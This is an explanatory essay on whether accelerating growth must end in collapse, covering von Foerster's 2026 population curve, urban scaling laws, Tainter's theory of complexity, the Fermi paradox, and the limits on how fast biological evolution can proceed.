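For their 1960 projection, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this curve to them:

population = 179 billion / (years left until 13 November 2026)^0.99

For 1958, with 69 years left, the curve gives 2.7 billion people. Willms writes the model as a power law in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, with a growth exponent p of about 2. Doubling the population therefore doubles its percentage growth rate, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

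Von Foerster and his colleagues explained this by cooperation. Fruit flies in a bottle compete harder as they multiply, but people can communicate, and a larger population can develop better technology. They expected food production to keep up, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the data of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30, so the fit looked stable.

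The acceleration was already ending when they published. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak growth rate to the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), while Roodman puts it in 1968. But world population stayed close to the curve for another three decades, and in 1987 Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

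*Another Doomsday?* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993. By then the curve required growth of 2.9% a year, well above the average of 1.6% for the past 70 years given in *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023). The world now has about 8.3 billion people, according to the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. The curve passed that number in 2004.

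Population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, not because parents were having more. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that families then chose to have fewer children as survival improved, contraception spread and people moved to cities. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that stopping population growth would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on large families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though most countries never imposed such taxes. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, more than a century after the growth rate peaked, and then decline.

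A growth exponent of about 2 can hold for two millennia and still give way to a slowdown. Growth slowed because extra food and wealth stopped leading to extra children, which broke the feedback loop, and not because any driver ran out. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this also ended the acceleration of technology, which had depended on a growing supply of people to do research. In his view, AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. He labelled the argument "very speculative", according to the notes to the podcast version (SSC Podcast, 2019).

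If Alexander is right, AI development lacks the link that broke in the 1960s. Parents had reasons to want fewer children, but a company that profits from its AI researchers has reasons to run more of them. The loop still depends on a human decision, because investors might stop paying for expansion. We can't infer from the population record how they would decide.

The population record is more useful as a warning about measurement. The growth rate peaked about 25 to 30 years before the total fell below the curve, so anyone tracking only the total would have missed the change for that long. The forecast date was also less certain than von Foerster and his colleagues' margin of 5.5 years either way implied, because that margin assumed the formula was right. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve ending in about 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits the population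 data reasonably well.

### Why larger cities need innovations more often

Cities are another example of growth that depends on contact between people. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China and found that many quantities scale as a power of population. When that power, called the scaling exponent, is above 1, the quantity rises faster than population. The last column below shows what the exponent implies for a city twice as large as another.

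| Quantity | Data | Scaling exponent | Amount per person in the larger city |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | United States, 2001 | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes | United States, 2003 | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages | United States, 2002 | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Total electricity use | Germany, 2002 | 1.07 | 5% more |
| Housing | United States, 1990 | 1.00 | the same |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 11% less |
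| Petrol stations | United States, 2001 | 0.77 | 15% less |

Infrastructure has exponents of about 0.8, because more people share each road and cable. Wealth, invention, crime and some infectious diseases have exponents of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The usual explanation for these higher exponents is that people in larger cities meet more people, and *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) develops this into a network model.

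Bettencourt and colleagues then ask what happens if a city uses its output first to maintain its existing population and then to add new people. In simplified notation, their equation is

dN/dt = (a × N^p − m × N) / c

Here N is the population, a × N^p is the city's output, m is the upkeep of one person and c is the output needed to add another. The exponent p, which sets how output scales with population, is also the growth exponent. If p is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all the output and the population levels off in an S-curve. If p is above 1 and the city starts large enough to cover its upkeep, the population reaches infinity at a finite date.

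Resources are limited, so the city's population never becomes infinite. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that before the date when the equation predicts it would, the city needs a major innovation that changes the equation's constants and starts a new growth curve. Each new curve starts from a larger population N, and the time to infinity is roughly proportional to 1/N^(p−1). Innovations therefore have to come at shorter and shorter intervals, or the city faces "stagnation or collapse".

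The intervals shrink slowly at the exponents in the table. With p at 1.2, a city must grow 32-fold before the interval halves. With p at 1.07, the figure for German electricity use and the only figure for total energy consumption, it must grow about 20,000-fold. The exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time, and a single city might not follow the same rule as it grows. *A unified theory of urban living* (Bettencourt and West, 2010) says it is unclear whether the economies of scale hold in cities developing extremely fast.

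A missed innovation also doesn't have to cause collapse. In the equation, only the output left over after upkeep goes into growth, so the population levels off if output stops rising. This is the stagnation that Bettencourt and colleagues mention. A fall in population would require a depleted store or a delayed response, as in the earlier cases of overshoot.

### Burnout and the deliberate turn to stability

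In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022), the astrobiologists Wong and Bartlett extend the city equation to whole civilisations. They suggest the world may behave like one enormous city, with an exponent above 1, because the internet lets people interact without living near each other. Crises would then arrive at ever shorter intervals. People need time to find and spread each innovation, and education limits how fast they learn. Once crises come faster than innovations, civilisation probably collapses or falls back to a weaker state. Wong and Bartlett call this asymptotic burnout.

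They add that growth makes shocks more dangerous. Fossil fuels brought climate change, and nuclear fission brought the threat of nuclear winter. Such a shock could delay an innovation just when the time available for it has become very short.

Wong and Bartlett think AI could raise the exponent, perhaps above 2, because AI systems could interact on a far larger scale than people, who have limited time and attention for dealing with one another. They consider 2 a threshold. Below it, they say, the intervals between crises add up to an infinite time, so a civilisation that meets every deadline can last forever. Above it, the intervals add up to a finite time, and growth has a definite end.

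This threshold depends on how much we assume the population grows between innovations. If it grows by equal amounts (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the intervals are proportional to 1/n^(p−1), and their total is finite only when p is above 2. If it instead grows by a constant factor, each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the total is finite for any p above 1. The table uses a p of 1.2 and a first interval of 100 years.

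| Cycle | Population with equal additions | Interval | Population with doubling | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 years | 1 | 100 years |
| 2 | 2 | 87 years | 2 | 87 years |
| 5 | 5 | 72 years | 16 | 57 years |
| 10 | 10 | 63 years | 512 | 29 years |
| 20 | 20 | 55 years | 524,288 | 7 years |
| All cycles | no limit | infinite total | no limit | 773 years in total |

A constant growth factor fits the equation better. If each innovation arrives when 90% of the time until the population would become infinite has passed, and upkeep is small compared with output, the population grows by the same factor in every cycle. An exponent of 2 then has no special significance, and Wong and Bartlett's reassurance about exponents between 1 and 2 no longer holds.

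But a finite total doesn't mean that growth will end in collapse either. Growth has to slow long before the end of such a series, because 20 doublings from today's population would mean almost nine quadrillion people. Innovations may also lengthen the intervals by changing the other constants, for example by increasing the resources needed to add a person. World population grew with an exponent of about 2 on von Foerster's curve, right at the proposed threshold, and growth slowed because families had fewer children.

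The comparison between crises and innovations applies more directly to AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up both the growth that causes shortages and the search for solutions. Software fixes might keep pace with the shortages, but new memory factories might not. If a solution came too late, growth would slow, which would also postpone the next shortage.

Wong and Bartlett's alternative to burnout is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises where it is heading and chooses stability and well-being over growth. It has to understand the danger and work out how to change course before burnout arrives. As partial precedents, they cite the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. In each case governments agreed to limit one dangerous activity while their economies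 kept growing. These precedents are better evidence for targeted limits on AI than for a whole civilisation's ability to give up growth. Wong and Bartlett also allow that a civilisation could turn to stability by accident, and the fall in birth rates is closer to that.

They list four assumptions:

1. The city growth equation is correct and also describes other large organisations of living things.
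2. Contact between people is what makes some urban quantities rise faster than population.
3. A civilisation connected online follows a similar equation, with an exponent above 1.
4. The reasoning also applies to alien civilisations, because it concerns interaction and not human biology.

The first assumption has a weakness. In the equation, all output beyond upkeep goes into adding people, but since the 1960s people have used much of their extra wealth to live better and raise fewer children. Nobody has shown that the third assumption holds, and Wong and Bartlett ask researchers to test it with worldwide data. They say there is no evidence yet for burnout beyond the laws that appear to govern living systems on Earth. Their historical examples don't provide any either. A volcano destroyed Pompeii and a nuclear accident emptied Pripyat, so neither city's failure came from growth outrunning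 innovation.

### Tainter and the cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's account of collapse, summarised by Roman (2023) in *Theories and Models*, doesn't require growth to accelerate. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Droughts, invasions and class conflict are weak explanations by themselves, because most societies had survived many such crises before the one that supposedly destroyed them. A theory of collapse has to explain why a society lost the ability to cope.

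Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, institutions and specialists, all of which need upkeep, and that later additions bring less benefit than the first ones. Suppose each new institution uses 10 units of resources a year, and successive ones bring in 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4. The society's yearly surplus is 30 after the first institution, peaks at 50 after the third and fourth, and falls to 46 after the fifth and 40 after the sixth. It could therefore absorb a shock of 45 units with five institutions but not with six. The sixth may still have seemed necessary, because it dealt with an urgent problem.

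Rome is the standard example of collapse. Its early conquests were so profitable that it could stop taxing its citizens, but later wars against Germanic tribes cost more than they brought in. The government put less silver in its coins to cover the expense, and gradually lost territory. This process lasted 400 years, which is slow compared with an intelligence explosion.

Tainter's mechanism is the best support for premise 4 outside ecology, because growth itself creates upkeep that a society later can't sustain. He applies it to research too. American inventors filed as many patent applications in 1958 as in 1946, but this took twice as many scientists and engineers and three times the investment.

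An obvious reply is that old ideas, unlike institutions, don't need money to maintain them. Naudé (2023) adds that researchers can combine old ideas into new ones almost without limit. He cites the economist Paul Romer's calculation that there are more possible recipes using ten chemical elements than seconds since the Big Bang. Innovation has also proved earlier predictions of disaster wrong. Naudé quotes an estimate that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser was feeding 48% of the world in 2008.

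Despite Romer's calculation, finding good recipes may get harder, because most recipes are useless and researchers could never test them all. Naudé himself considers a collapse inevitable, even with new ideas, though he hopes that it would clear away obsolete structures and allow a new kind of economy to grow.

Tainter's account fits the organisations around AI algorithms better than the algorithms themselves. A more efficient training method lowers running costs, but security teams, monitoring systems and regulators add to them, and an AI company may need more of each as its systems become more capable. AI might do much of that work cheaply, though. Tainter doubts that mathematical models can capture such processes, while the historian Peter Turchin argues that a field like this matures only when it has mathematical models. Without measured costs and benefits, nobody can say how close a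 modern society or an AI company is to the point where its surplus starts to fall.

### What silent skies can and cannot show

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, although the universe is old and contains an enormous number of planets. From this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, some people infer that technological civilisations destroy themselves soon after they begin to grow quickly.

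Naudé (2026) makes this argument about industrial growth in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a discussion paper from the IZA network of labour economists. He calls the Industrial Revolution a possible Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. He compares economic growth since 1700 to a tumour, which grows until its host can no longer support it.

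Naudé's estimates of the time left vary widely. One uses the doomsday argument, which treats people alive today as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so there is an even chance that fewer than 117 billion are still to come. At 134 million births a year, it would take 873 years for that many people to be born. The calculation doesn't take industry into account, and lower birth rates would lengthen the estimate. Another estimate dates industrial civilisation from 1700 and gives it between 8 and 13,000 more years, which is consistent with either a brief burst or a very long history.

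Naudé calculates that if artificial superintelligence raised economic growth to 35% a year and energy use kept pace, waste heat would boil the oceans in about 26 years. He assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as the economy, but he leaves this out of the final division. Including it gives 30 years, which he also reports. Both figures require a 12,000-fold increase in energy use. The heat released would be almost twice the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, so solar panels on the ground couldn't supply the energy. Like von Foerster's date, the result shows that a growth rate can't continue, but people might stop raising energy use before the planet became uninhabitable.

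The silence is weak evidence because several very different histories would produce it. The expected number of visible civilisations is the number of suitable planets, multiplied by the chance that a civilisation arises on each and the chance that it then becomes visible. With a million suitable planets, the expected number is 0.1 if one in ten million produces a civilisation and all of these become visible. It is also 0.1 if one in ten produces a civilisation but only one in a million of these becomes visible. Civilisations are extremely rare in the first case and common in the second, but in both we would probably see none.

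Naudé leans towards the second case, partly because of an argument by Mills and colleagues (2025). They propose that people appeared late in Earth's history because the planet became suitable for them only recently, rather than because evolution had to get through a series of very unlikely steps. That would make civilisations less improbable, but doesn't establish how often they arise elsewhere.

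Even if civilisations are common, they may be invisible for reasons other than collapse. They might stay at home, travel between stars might be too difficult, or astronomers might be searching for the wrong signals. Naudé also raises the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation. In Wong and Bartlett's theory, civilisations that collapse and those that choose stability are both hard to see from a distance. They say the lack of signals would be the same whatever share of civilisations chose stability, so it isn't evidence for burnout over a lasting plateau.

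AI that destroys its makers is an even weaker explanation for the silence, because astronomers might expect to see the AI's work if it survived and kept expanding. It would explain an empty sky only if the AI collapsed too, stopped expanding or stayed hidden.

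## Why biological evolution is slow, and what followed its bursts

Premise 5 is that biological evolution has lasted because it is slow. Evolution is slow mainly because organisms take time to reproduce, useful mutations are rare, and a population that replaces too many gene variants at once may die out. It has lasted because the sun supplies fresh energy every day and because changes in climate, food and rival species keep altering which traits are useful. The limits on its speed don't explain why it has lasted. Evolution has also had fast periods, which mostly gave way to slower change.

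### What sets the pace

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, usually a copying error, that can create a new variant of a gene. Offspring inherit their parents' variants. In natural selection, a variant becomes more common because its carriers leave more offspring than the carriers of another variant. Chance also changes how common variants are, especially in small populations.

Selection can change a population only as fast as its members reproduce. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can go through six or seven generations a day in a laboratory, while a human generation takes 25 to 30 years. Three hundred generations therefore take about 45 days for the bacterium and about 8,000 years for people.

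Useful mutations are also rare, and most of them disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them. In a large sexual population, a new variant that raises the number of offspring by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading. Suppose such a mutation occurs once in ten million births. A species with 100,000 births per generation gets one every 100 generations on average, and one that spreads every 5,000. A species with ten million births per generation gets one that spreads every 50 generations. Large populations can therefore adapt much faster than small ones.

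### Haldane's cost of selection

Even when a population has plenty of useful variants, they can't all spread at once. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane explained why in his 1957 paper *The Cost of Natural Selection* (in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane*, 1990), using the peppered moth as an example. When smoke blackened tree trunks in industrial England, birds could see pale moths more easily than dark ones, and could halve the proportion of pale moths in a day. If ten other independent traits had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 moths of the original type would have survived. The species could have survived ten such episodes if they had happened in different centuries.

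Haldane then calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one variant with another. In the simplest case, each organism carries one copy of the gene. Let q be the share of the population with the old variant, and let k be the extra share of those organisms that die in each generation. Selection then kills a fraction k × q of the population per generation, and q falls at a rate of about k × q × (1 − q). Dividing the first by the second gives the deaths needed for each small fall in q:

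deaths per unit fall in q = 1 / (1 − q)

The strength of selection, k, has cancelled out. Weaker selection kills fewer organisms per generation but takes proportionally more generations. If the new variant starts at a frequency of p₀, the total number of deaths, as a multiple of the population, is

D = ln(1/p₀)

For a variant that starts in one organism in 10,000, D is 9.2, so the replacement takes about nine times as many deaths as there are organisms in a generation. For animals and plants that carry two copies of each gene, the multiple is usually between 10 and 100, and Haldane took 30 as typical. Very strong selection requires fewer deaths because it removes the old variant within a few generations.

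If a species replaces one gene variant every n generations, its capacity to reproduce falls to about e^(−30/n) of what it would be if every member had the best variants. The species loses about 10% of that capacity when n is 300, half when n is 43, and 98% when n is 7.5. A 98% loss would probably drive it extinct. Haldane thought 300 generations was a plausible average. At that rate, two species would need at least 300,000 generations to come to differ in 1,000 genes.

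Haldane compared this with a fossil-based estimate that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to evolve. The agreement is loose, because he had to guess how many genes separate two species, and mammal generations range from months to decades. He expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

According to Kimura and Crow in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, the mathematician William Feller argued that the cost of selection may be much lower than Haldane estimated, because Haldane had neglected how selection changes population size. Haldane did recognise that a moderate loss of reproductive capacity has little effect in crowded habitats, where food or disease limits numbers. Many young animals die there anyway, so selection may only change which ones die. The limit matters more where a species is barely replacing itself. The biologist Nunney later applied it to conservation,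 recommending linking small populations because the combined population could adapt to a changing environment when the separate ones could not.

### How much information selection can add

A limit on gene replacement also limits how fast a species can gain information about its environment. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options. As *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, the geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that Haldane's cost equals the information gained by fixing a variant, or spreading it to every member of the population. In the example above, the cost of 9.2, which uses natural logarithms, equals 13.3 bits. If selective deaths equal a tenth of the population per generation, the replacement takes 92 generations, and the species gains about one seventh of a bit in each.

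The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for sexual species in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation, and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If sex also mixes the parents' genomes, the population can gain a number of bits per generation proportional to the square root of G.

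For example, in a population with random genomes of 10,000 bits, the average member has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the fitter half raises the average by about 40. Without sex, repeated selection soon leaves only copies of the best genomes, and further progress depends on new mutations. With sex, each child gets a new mixture of its parents' bits, which restores much of the spread, and the next round of selection adds more than 30 good bits to the average. One death can also remove many bad bits at once, which helps explain why sexual populations don't need a separate death for each one.

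MacKay's result conflicts with a limit that Robert Worden derived in 1995. According to *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a species averaging N offspring per pair can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. The limit is one bit with four offspring and three with sixteen, and sex doesn't raise it. For a genome with 100 million bits, MacKay's formula gives about 10,000 bits per generation.

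The two limits partly measure different things. MacKay counts good bits in the genome, while Worden counts how narrowly selection has specified the observable traits of a species. If a population goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed, it gains one bit by Worden's measure, however many DNA letters affect eye colour.

Worden's main objection is that MacKay added up the effects of the bits. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs every enzyme, so Worden argues that fitness is closer to a product than a sum. This alone doesn't refute MacKay's result, because his model depends only on which half of the population is fitter. If each good bit multiplies fitness by a fixed amount, the organisms with the most good bits still rank highest. The objection is strongest where one faulty part disables the whole, or where a change helps only in combination with others.

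Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, and C measures how much the population's members differ in fitness. The value of k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. A sexual population of 1,000 with a C of 0.001 could therefore gain up to two bits per generation.

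Weak selection uses these fitness differences most efficiently. To guarantee that a particular newborn variant takes over a population of 100, selection can let only its carrier reproduce for one generation. This gains 6.6 bits and uses 6.6 units of C. Selection that only slightly improves the variant's chances gains far fewer bits, but up to 100 per unit of C. Hledík and his co-authors say earlier limits were much stricter because they came from models without chance. Weak selection on many genes is also realistic, since many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

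Selection also has to maintain genetic information, because mutations keep damaging it. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 selected sites in the genome kept 88 bits of information indefinitely, with only tiny differences in fitness. If selection stopped, mutation would gradually erase those bits.

Biologists haven't agreed on a single measure of this information. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes another, based on how much can be learned about organisms from their environments and vice versa. The range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation therefore reflects different definitions as well as different biology. All these limits depend on reproduction, so even at the highest, a species with long generations would still evolve slowly in calendar time.

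### Twelve populations of bacteria

Evolution might also slow down because it uses up the available improvements. The biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 that can test this. He started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and has kept them in nearly constant conditions. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, the sugar that limits growth. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete against its descendants. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates.

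For about the first 2,000 generations, mutations with large benefits raised the bacteria's fitness quickly, in visible steps, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017). After that the gains became much smaller.

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves with the results of the first 50,000 generations. With w for fitness relative to the ancestor and t for the number of generations, they are

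with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431)

without a ceiling: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

The first curve approaches 1.70 and never passes it. The second keeps rising, but each doubling of the number of generations eventually adds only about 7%.

| Generations | Time at 6.6 generations a day | Fitness with a ceiling | Fitness without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.49 | 1.46 |
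| 50,000 | 21 years | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1 million | 415 years | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 415,000 years | 1.70 | 4.34 |

The curve without a ceiling fitted the data much better. It also predicted later fitness accurately when the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, whereas the other curve predicted too little improvement.

Lenski and colleagues then tested both predictions on newer generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out three that no longer suited the standard test. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3%, and the curve without one predicted 3.9%. The measured gain averaged 5.1%, and all nine populations improved. The gains were too small to show whether improvement was still slowing over that period.

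Two effects could explain the slowdown. A beneficial mutation usually helps a well-adapted bacterium less than a poorly adapted one. Lineages with different beneficial mutations also compete, so some of these mutations disappear when their carriers lose. A model with both effects produces the curve without a ceiling. It also correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster.

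These results don't prove that improvement is unlimited. At 50,000 generations, the two curves differ by only 3%, and a curve with a much higher ceiling might fit as well as the one with no ceiling. Other evidence for a curve with no ceiling is weaker. A refit of Lenski's data in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* also favoured that curve when fitness was measured per generation. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (2018) compared several models using yeast populations that had evolved for about 500 generations. A curve with no ceiling was the most probable, but the data did not rule out any of the other models.

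In a constant environment, evolution uses up the easy improvements. But the bacteria continue to improve for far longer than we would expect if fitness had a fixed upper limit, and they keep the fitness they have already gained.

### How surroundings and sunlight renew the drivers

Outside the laboratory, the environment changes, and different traits become useful. A mutation for thicker fur may not help a mammal in a warm climate but may help its descendants in an ice age. So a species that has evolved nearly every improvement for its old conditions can have many left to evolve when those conditions change.

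Other species can keep up selection pressure even if the climate never changes. If a parasite becomes better at infecting the most common type of host, hosts of a rarer type survive better. They then become common, and the parasite adapts to them. In 1963, Haldane and S. D. Jayakar described this advantage of being rare. Such a contest can continue as long as both species survive, although neither may end up better off.

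Organisms also sometimes gain access to a new resource. Lenski's liquid has contained citrate from the start, but the ancestral bacteria couldn't eat it in the presence of oxygen. After about 31,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to do so.

All this activity needs energy. Lenski's bacteria depend on a daily supply of glucose, and most life on Earth depends on sunlight, which plants and algae turn into food. Some organisms live on chemical energy from rocks and hot springs instead. Using sunlight doesn't reduce the future supply, although the sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth too hot for most life in about a billion years. Living things also recycle the carbon, nitrogen and phosphorus in their bodies.

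A single species can still exhaust its food, as the reindeer on St Matthew Island largely did, and most species don't last long by geological standards. Haldane cites an estimate that an average genus (group of closely related species) of carnivorous mammals lasts about eight million years, and suggests that a vertebrate species lasts about one million. Well over 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. Life as a whole has lasted for billions of years partly because surviving species can take over the habitats and food of those that disappear.

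### Fast change after long waits

Haldane allowed an exception to his speed limit. The first vertebrates on land, or the first colonists of an island, may be poorly adapted but have no competitors and few predators. Such a species could survive even if selection cut its reproductive capacity to a tenth of its adapted descendants' capacity, so it could evolve very quickly.

A smaller example comes from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, where some ricefishes live in rivers and others moved into lakes. *Increased phenotypic diversity as a consequence of ecological opportunity* (2025) estimates that body shape evolved almost four times as fast in the lake species as in the river species, and about 11 times as fast as in the study's ricefishes from outside Sulawesi. The head also evolved faster in the lake species, but by a smaller margin.

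The best-known burst is the Cambrian explosion, which began about 539 million years ago. Most of the main groups of animals, including early relatives of insects, snails and vertebrates, first appear as fossils within the next 20 to 25 million years. Estimates of the explosion's length vary because some researchers count from the first burrows and small shells, and others from the more varied animals that came later. Some groups probably originated earlier but left no fossils that anyone has found.

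The Cambrian explosion was brief only on the geological scale. It lasted about 20 million years, which is 20 million generations for animals that reproduce once a year. Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013) estimated that the bodies of arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, evolved about four times as fast during the explosion as afterwards, and their genes about five and a half times as fast. Those estimates depend on when arthropods originated, because an earlier origin would spread the same changes over a longer time.

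Fossils of individual species often show a similar contrast. In 1972, the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, the theory that most species change little for millions of years and that most change happens quickly, when a small population splits off and becomes a new species. This can still take tens of thousands of years, a period that may leave almost no trace in a layer of rock. Other biologists replied that gaps in the fossil record can make gradual change look sudden.

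Later studies give clearer support for pulses of change than for the idea that change happens only when species split. *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs* (2021) found that body size in crocodiles and their extinct relatives changed at a steady background rate, with short periods of faster change. A measure called kappa, which is 0 if all change happens when species split and 1 if change builds up steadily, was 0.4 for this group and 0.7 for the extinct sea scorpions in *Convergent evolution of giant size in eurypterids* (2024). For the sea scorpions, models that allowed pulses at any time fitted even better. Several groups of sea scorpions became giants in such pulses, apparently without needing a rise in oxygen or a particular temperature.

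A large change over millions of years doesn't require unusual steps. *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism* (2022) identified 417 branches of the mammal family tree along which body size had shifted in one direction. The average change along these branches was more than fivefold, but the typical rate was only about 35% per million years. For a mammal with a five-year generation, this is about 0.00015% per generation, which is too little to notice.

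Evolution is often much faster than that when measured over short periods. In *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, Uyeda and colleagues (2011) combined body-size data from recent populations, fossils and comparisons between living species. Over periods of less than about a million years, size often changed quickly but stayed within narrow limits. Large, lasting differences typically took about a million years or more to accumulate. The best-fitting model combined small fluctuations with rare bursts.

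Suppose the lizards in a population evolve to be 5% larger during a wet century, then shrink back during the dry century that follows. They evolve quickly in both, but after 200 years they are the same size as at the start. A lasting change needs a cause that doesn't reverse, such as a permanent move to a new habitat or food source. The million-year figure is therefore mostly the wait for such a cause, and the burst may be much shorter. The figure also comes only from body size, so complex organs or behaviour may evolve on a different timescale.

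### What happened after the bursts

When a group of species reaches a new habitat, many ecological roles there may be unfilled. Biologists call the spread of one ancestor's descendants into many such roles an adaptive radiation. The theory predicts an "early burst", in which species multiply and diversify quickly at first, then slow down as they fill the available roles (Pincheira-Donoso, Harvey and Ruta, 2015, *What defines an adaptive radiation?*).

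In 2010, Harmon and colleagues looked for this pattern in the body size and shape of 49 groups of living animals. Early bursts were rare. Most groups fitted other models better, such as change at a constant rate or change around an optimal size.

Later researchers questioned whether these tests could have detected early bursts. *From Dinosaurs to Modern Bird Diversity* (2014) notes that the commonly used tests have little statistical power. The groups tested were also about 24 million years old on average, while famous radiations such as Darwin's finches are only about two million years old, so later changes may have hidden similar bursts in the older groups. The theory also predicts a slowdown as the number of species grows, and that number need not track time exactly. Some later studies found a slowdown linked to the number of species in groups where Harmon and colleagues had found none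 over time.

Tests on living species also lack most of the evidence. If 30 species existed during a burst and only three have living descendants, a comparison of living animals contains almost no trace of the other 27, which fossils can show directly. Puttick (2018), in *Mixed evidence for early bursts of morphological evolution in extant clades*, says early bursts are common in the fossil record. Puttick developed a test that allows a burst to begin in one branch of a family tree, and applied it to the body sizes of living mammals, birds, lizards and snakes. The results were mixed, so missing fossils and weak tests may not explain the whole difference between the fossil record and living species.

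A group may also have several bursts instead of one at the start. *The multi-peak adaptive landscape of crocodylomorph body size evolution* (2019) found that the early-burst model poorly explained the body sizes of crocodiles and their extinct relatives, and suggests that new opportunities may have appeared throughout the group's history. Benson and colleagues (2014) estimated the weights of hundreds of dinosaur species and found that in most groups size evolved rapidly at first and then more slowly. But the line that led to birds kept evolving new sizes for well over 100 million years.

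Such a slowdown isn't a collapse. The species that filled the available roles usually survived for a long time, and their descendants could diversify again when conditions changed. Most of the main animal groups from the Cambrian explosion still exist, although few, if any, comparably distinct body plans have evolved since.

Some groups that evolved in a burst did later disappear. The archaeocyaths, sponge-like animals that built the first animal reefs, spread during the Cambrian explosion and had almost vanished about 15 million years later. Low-oxygen seawater is one suspected cause, and nobody has shown that they died out because they had evolved too quickly. An asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs other than birds 66 million years ago, long after the dinosaurs' early burst.

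Extinctions also made room for new bursts. Mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years, and most of them were small. After the impact caused a mass extinction, mammals evolved a much wider range of sizes and diets.

### The rise of oxygen

The Great Oxidation Event, which began about 2.4 billion years ago, is the clearest case of organisms undermining the conditions for other life. The early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria, a group of microbes, evolved a form of photosynthesis that uses sunlight to split water and releases oxygen as waste. At first, reactions with iron and volcanic gases removed this oxygen. Once cyanobacteria produced it faster than these reactions removed it, oxygen built up in the air.

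Oxygen damages cells that have no chemical defences against it, and nearly all earlier life had evolved without needing any. Oxygen may also have destroyed much of the methane that kept the planet warm, and some researchers think this loss helped cause a severe ice age. The cyanobacteria hadn't run out of any resource, but their success changed the environment for other organisms.

Nobody knows how many species died as oxygen built up, though popular accounts often call this the first mass extinction. Microbes leave few fossils that can be identified by species, so scientists can't count species before and after as they can for animals with shells or bones. Oxygen also built up unevenly over a very long time, perhaps slowly enough for many microbes to evolve defences or retreat to places without it. Descendants of those that retreated still live in mud, deep water and animals' intestines.

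Some chemical evidence does suggest a large decline, though at the end of the event. Hodgskiss and colleagues (2019) analysed minerals from Canada that preserve a trace of the ancient atmosphere. They inferred that total photosynthesis fell sharply about two billion years ago, possibly because nutrients had become scarce. This decline resembles an overshoot, but they estimated how much living things produced worldwide, which can't show how many species disappeared.

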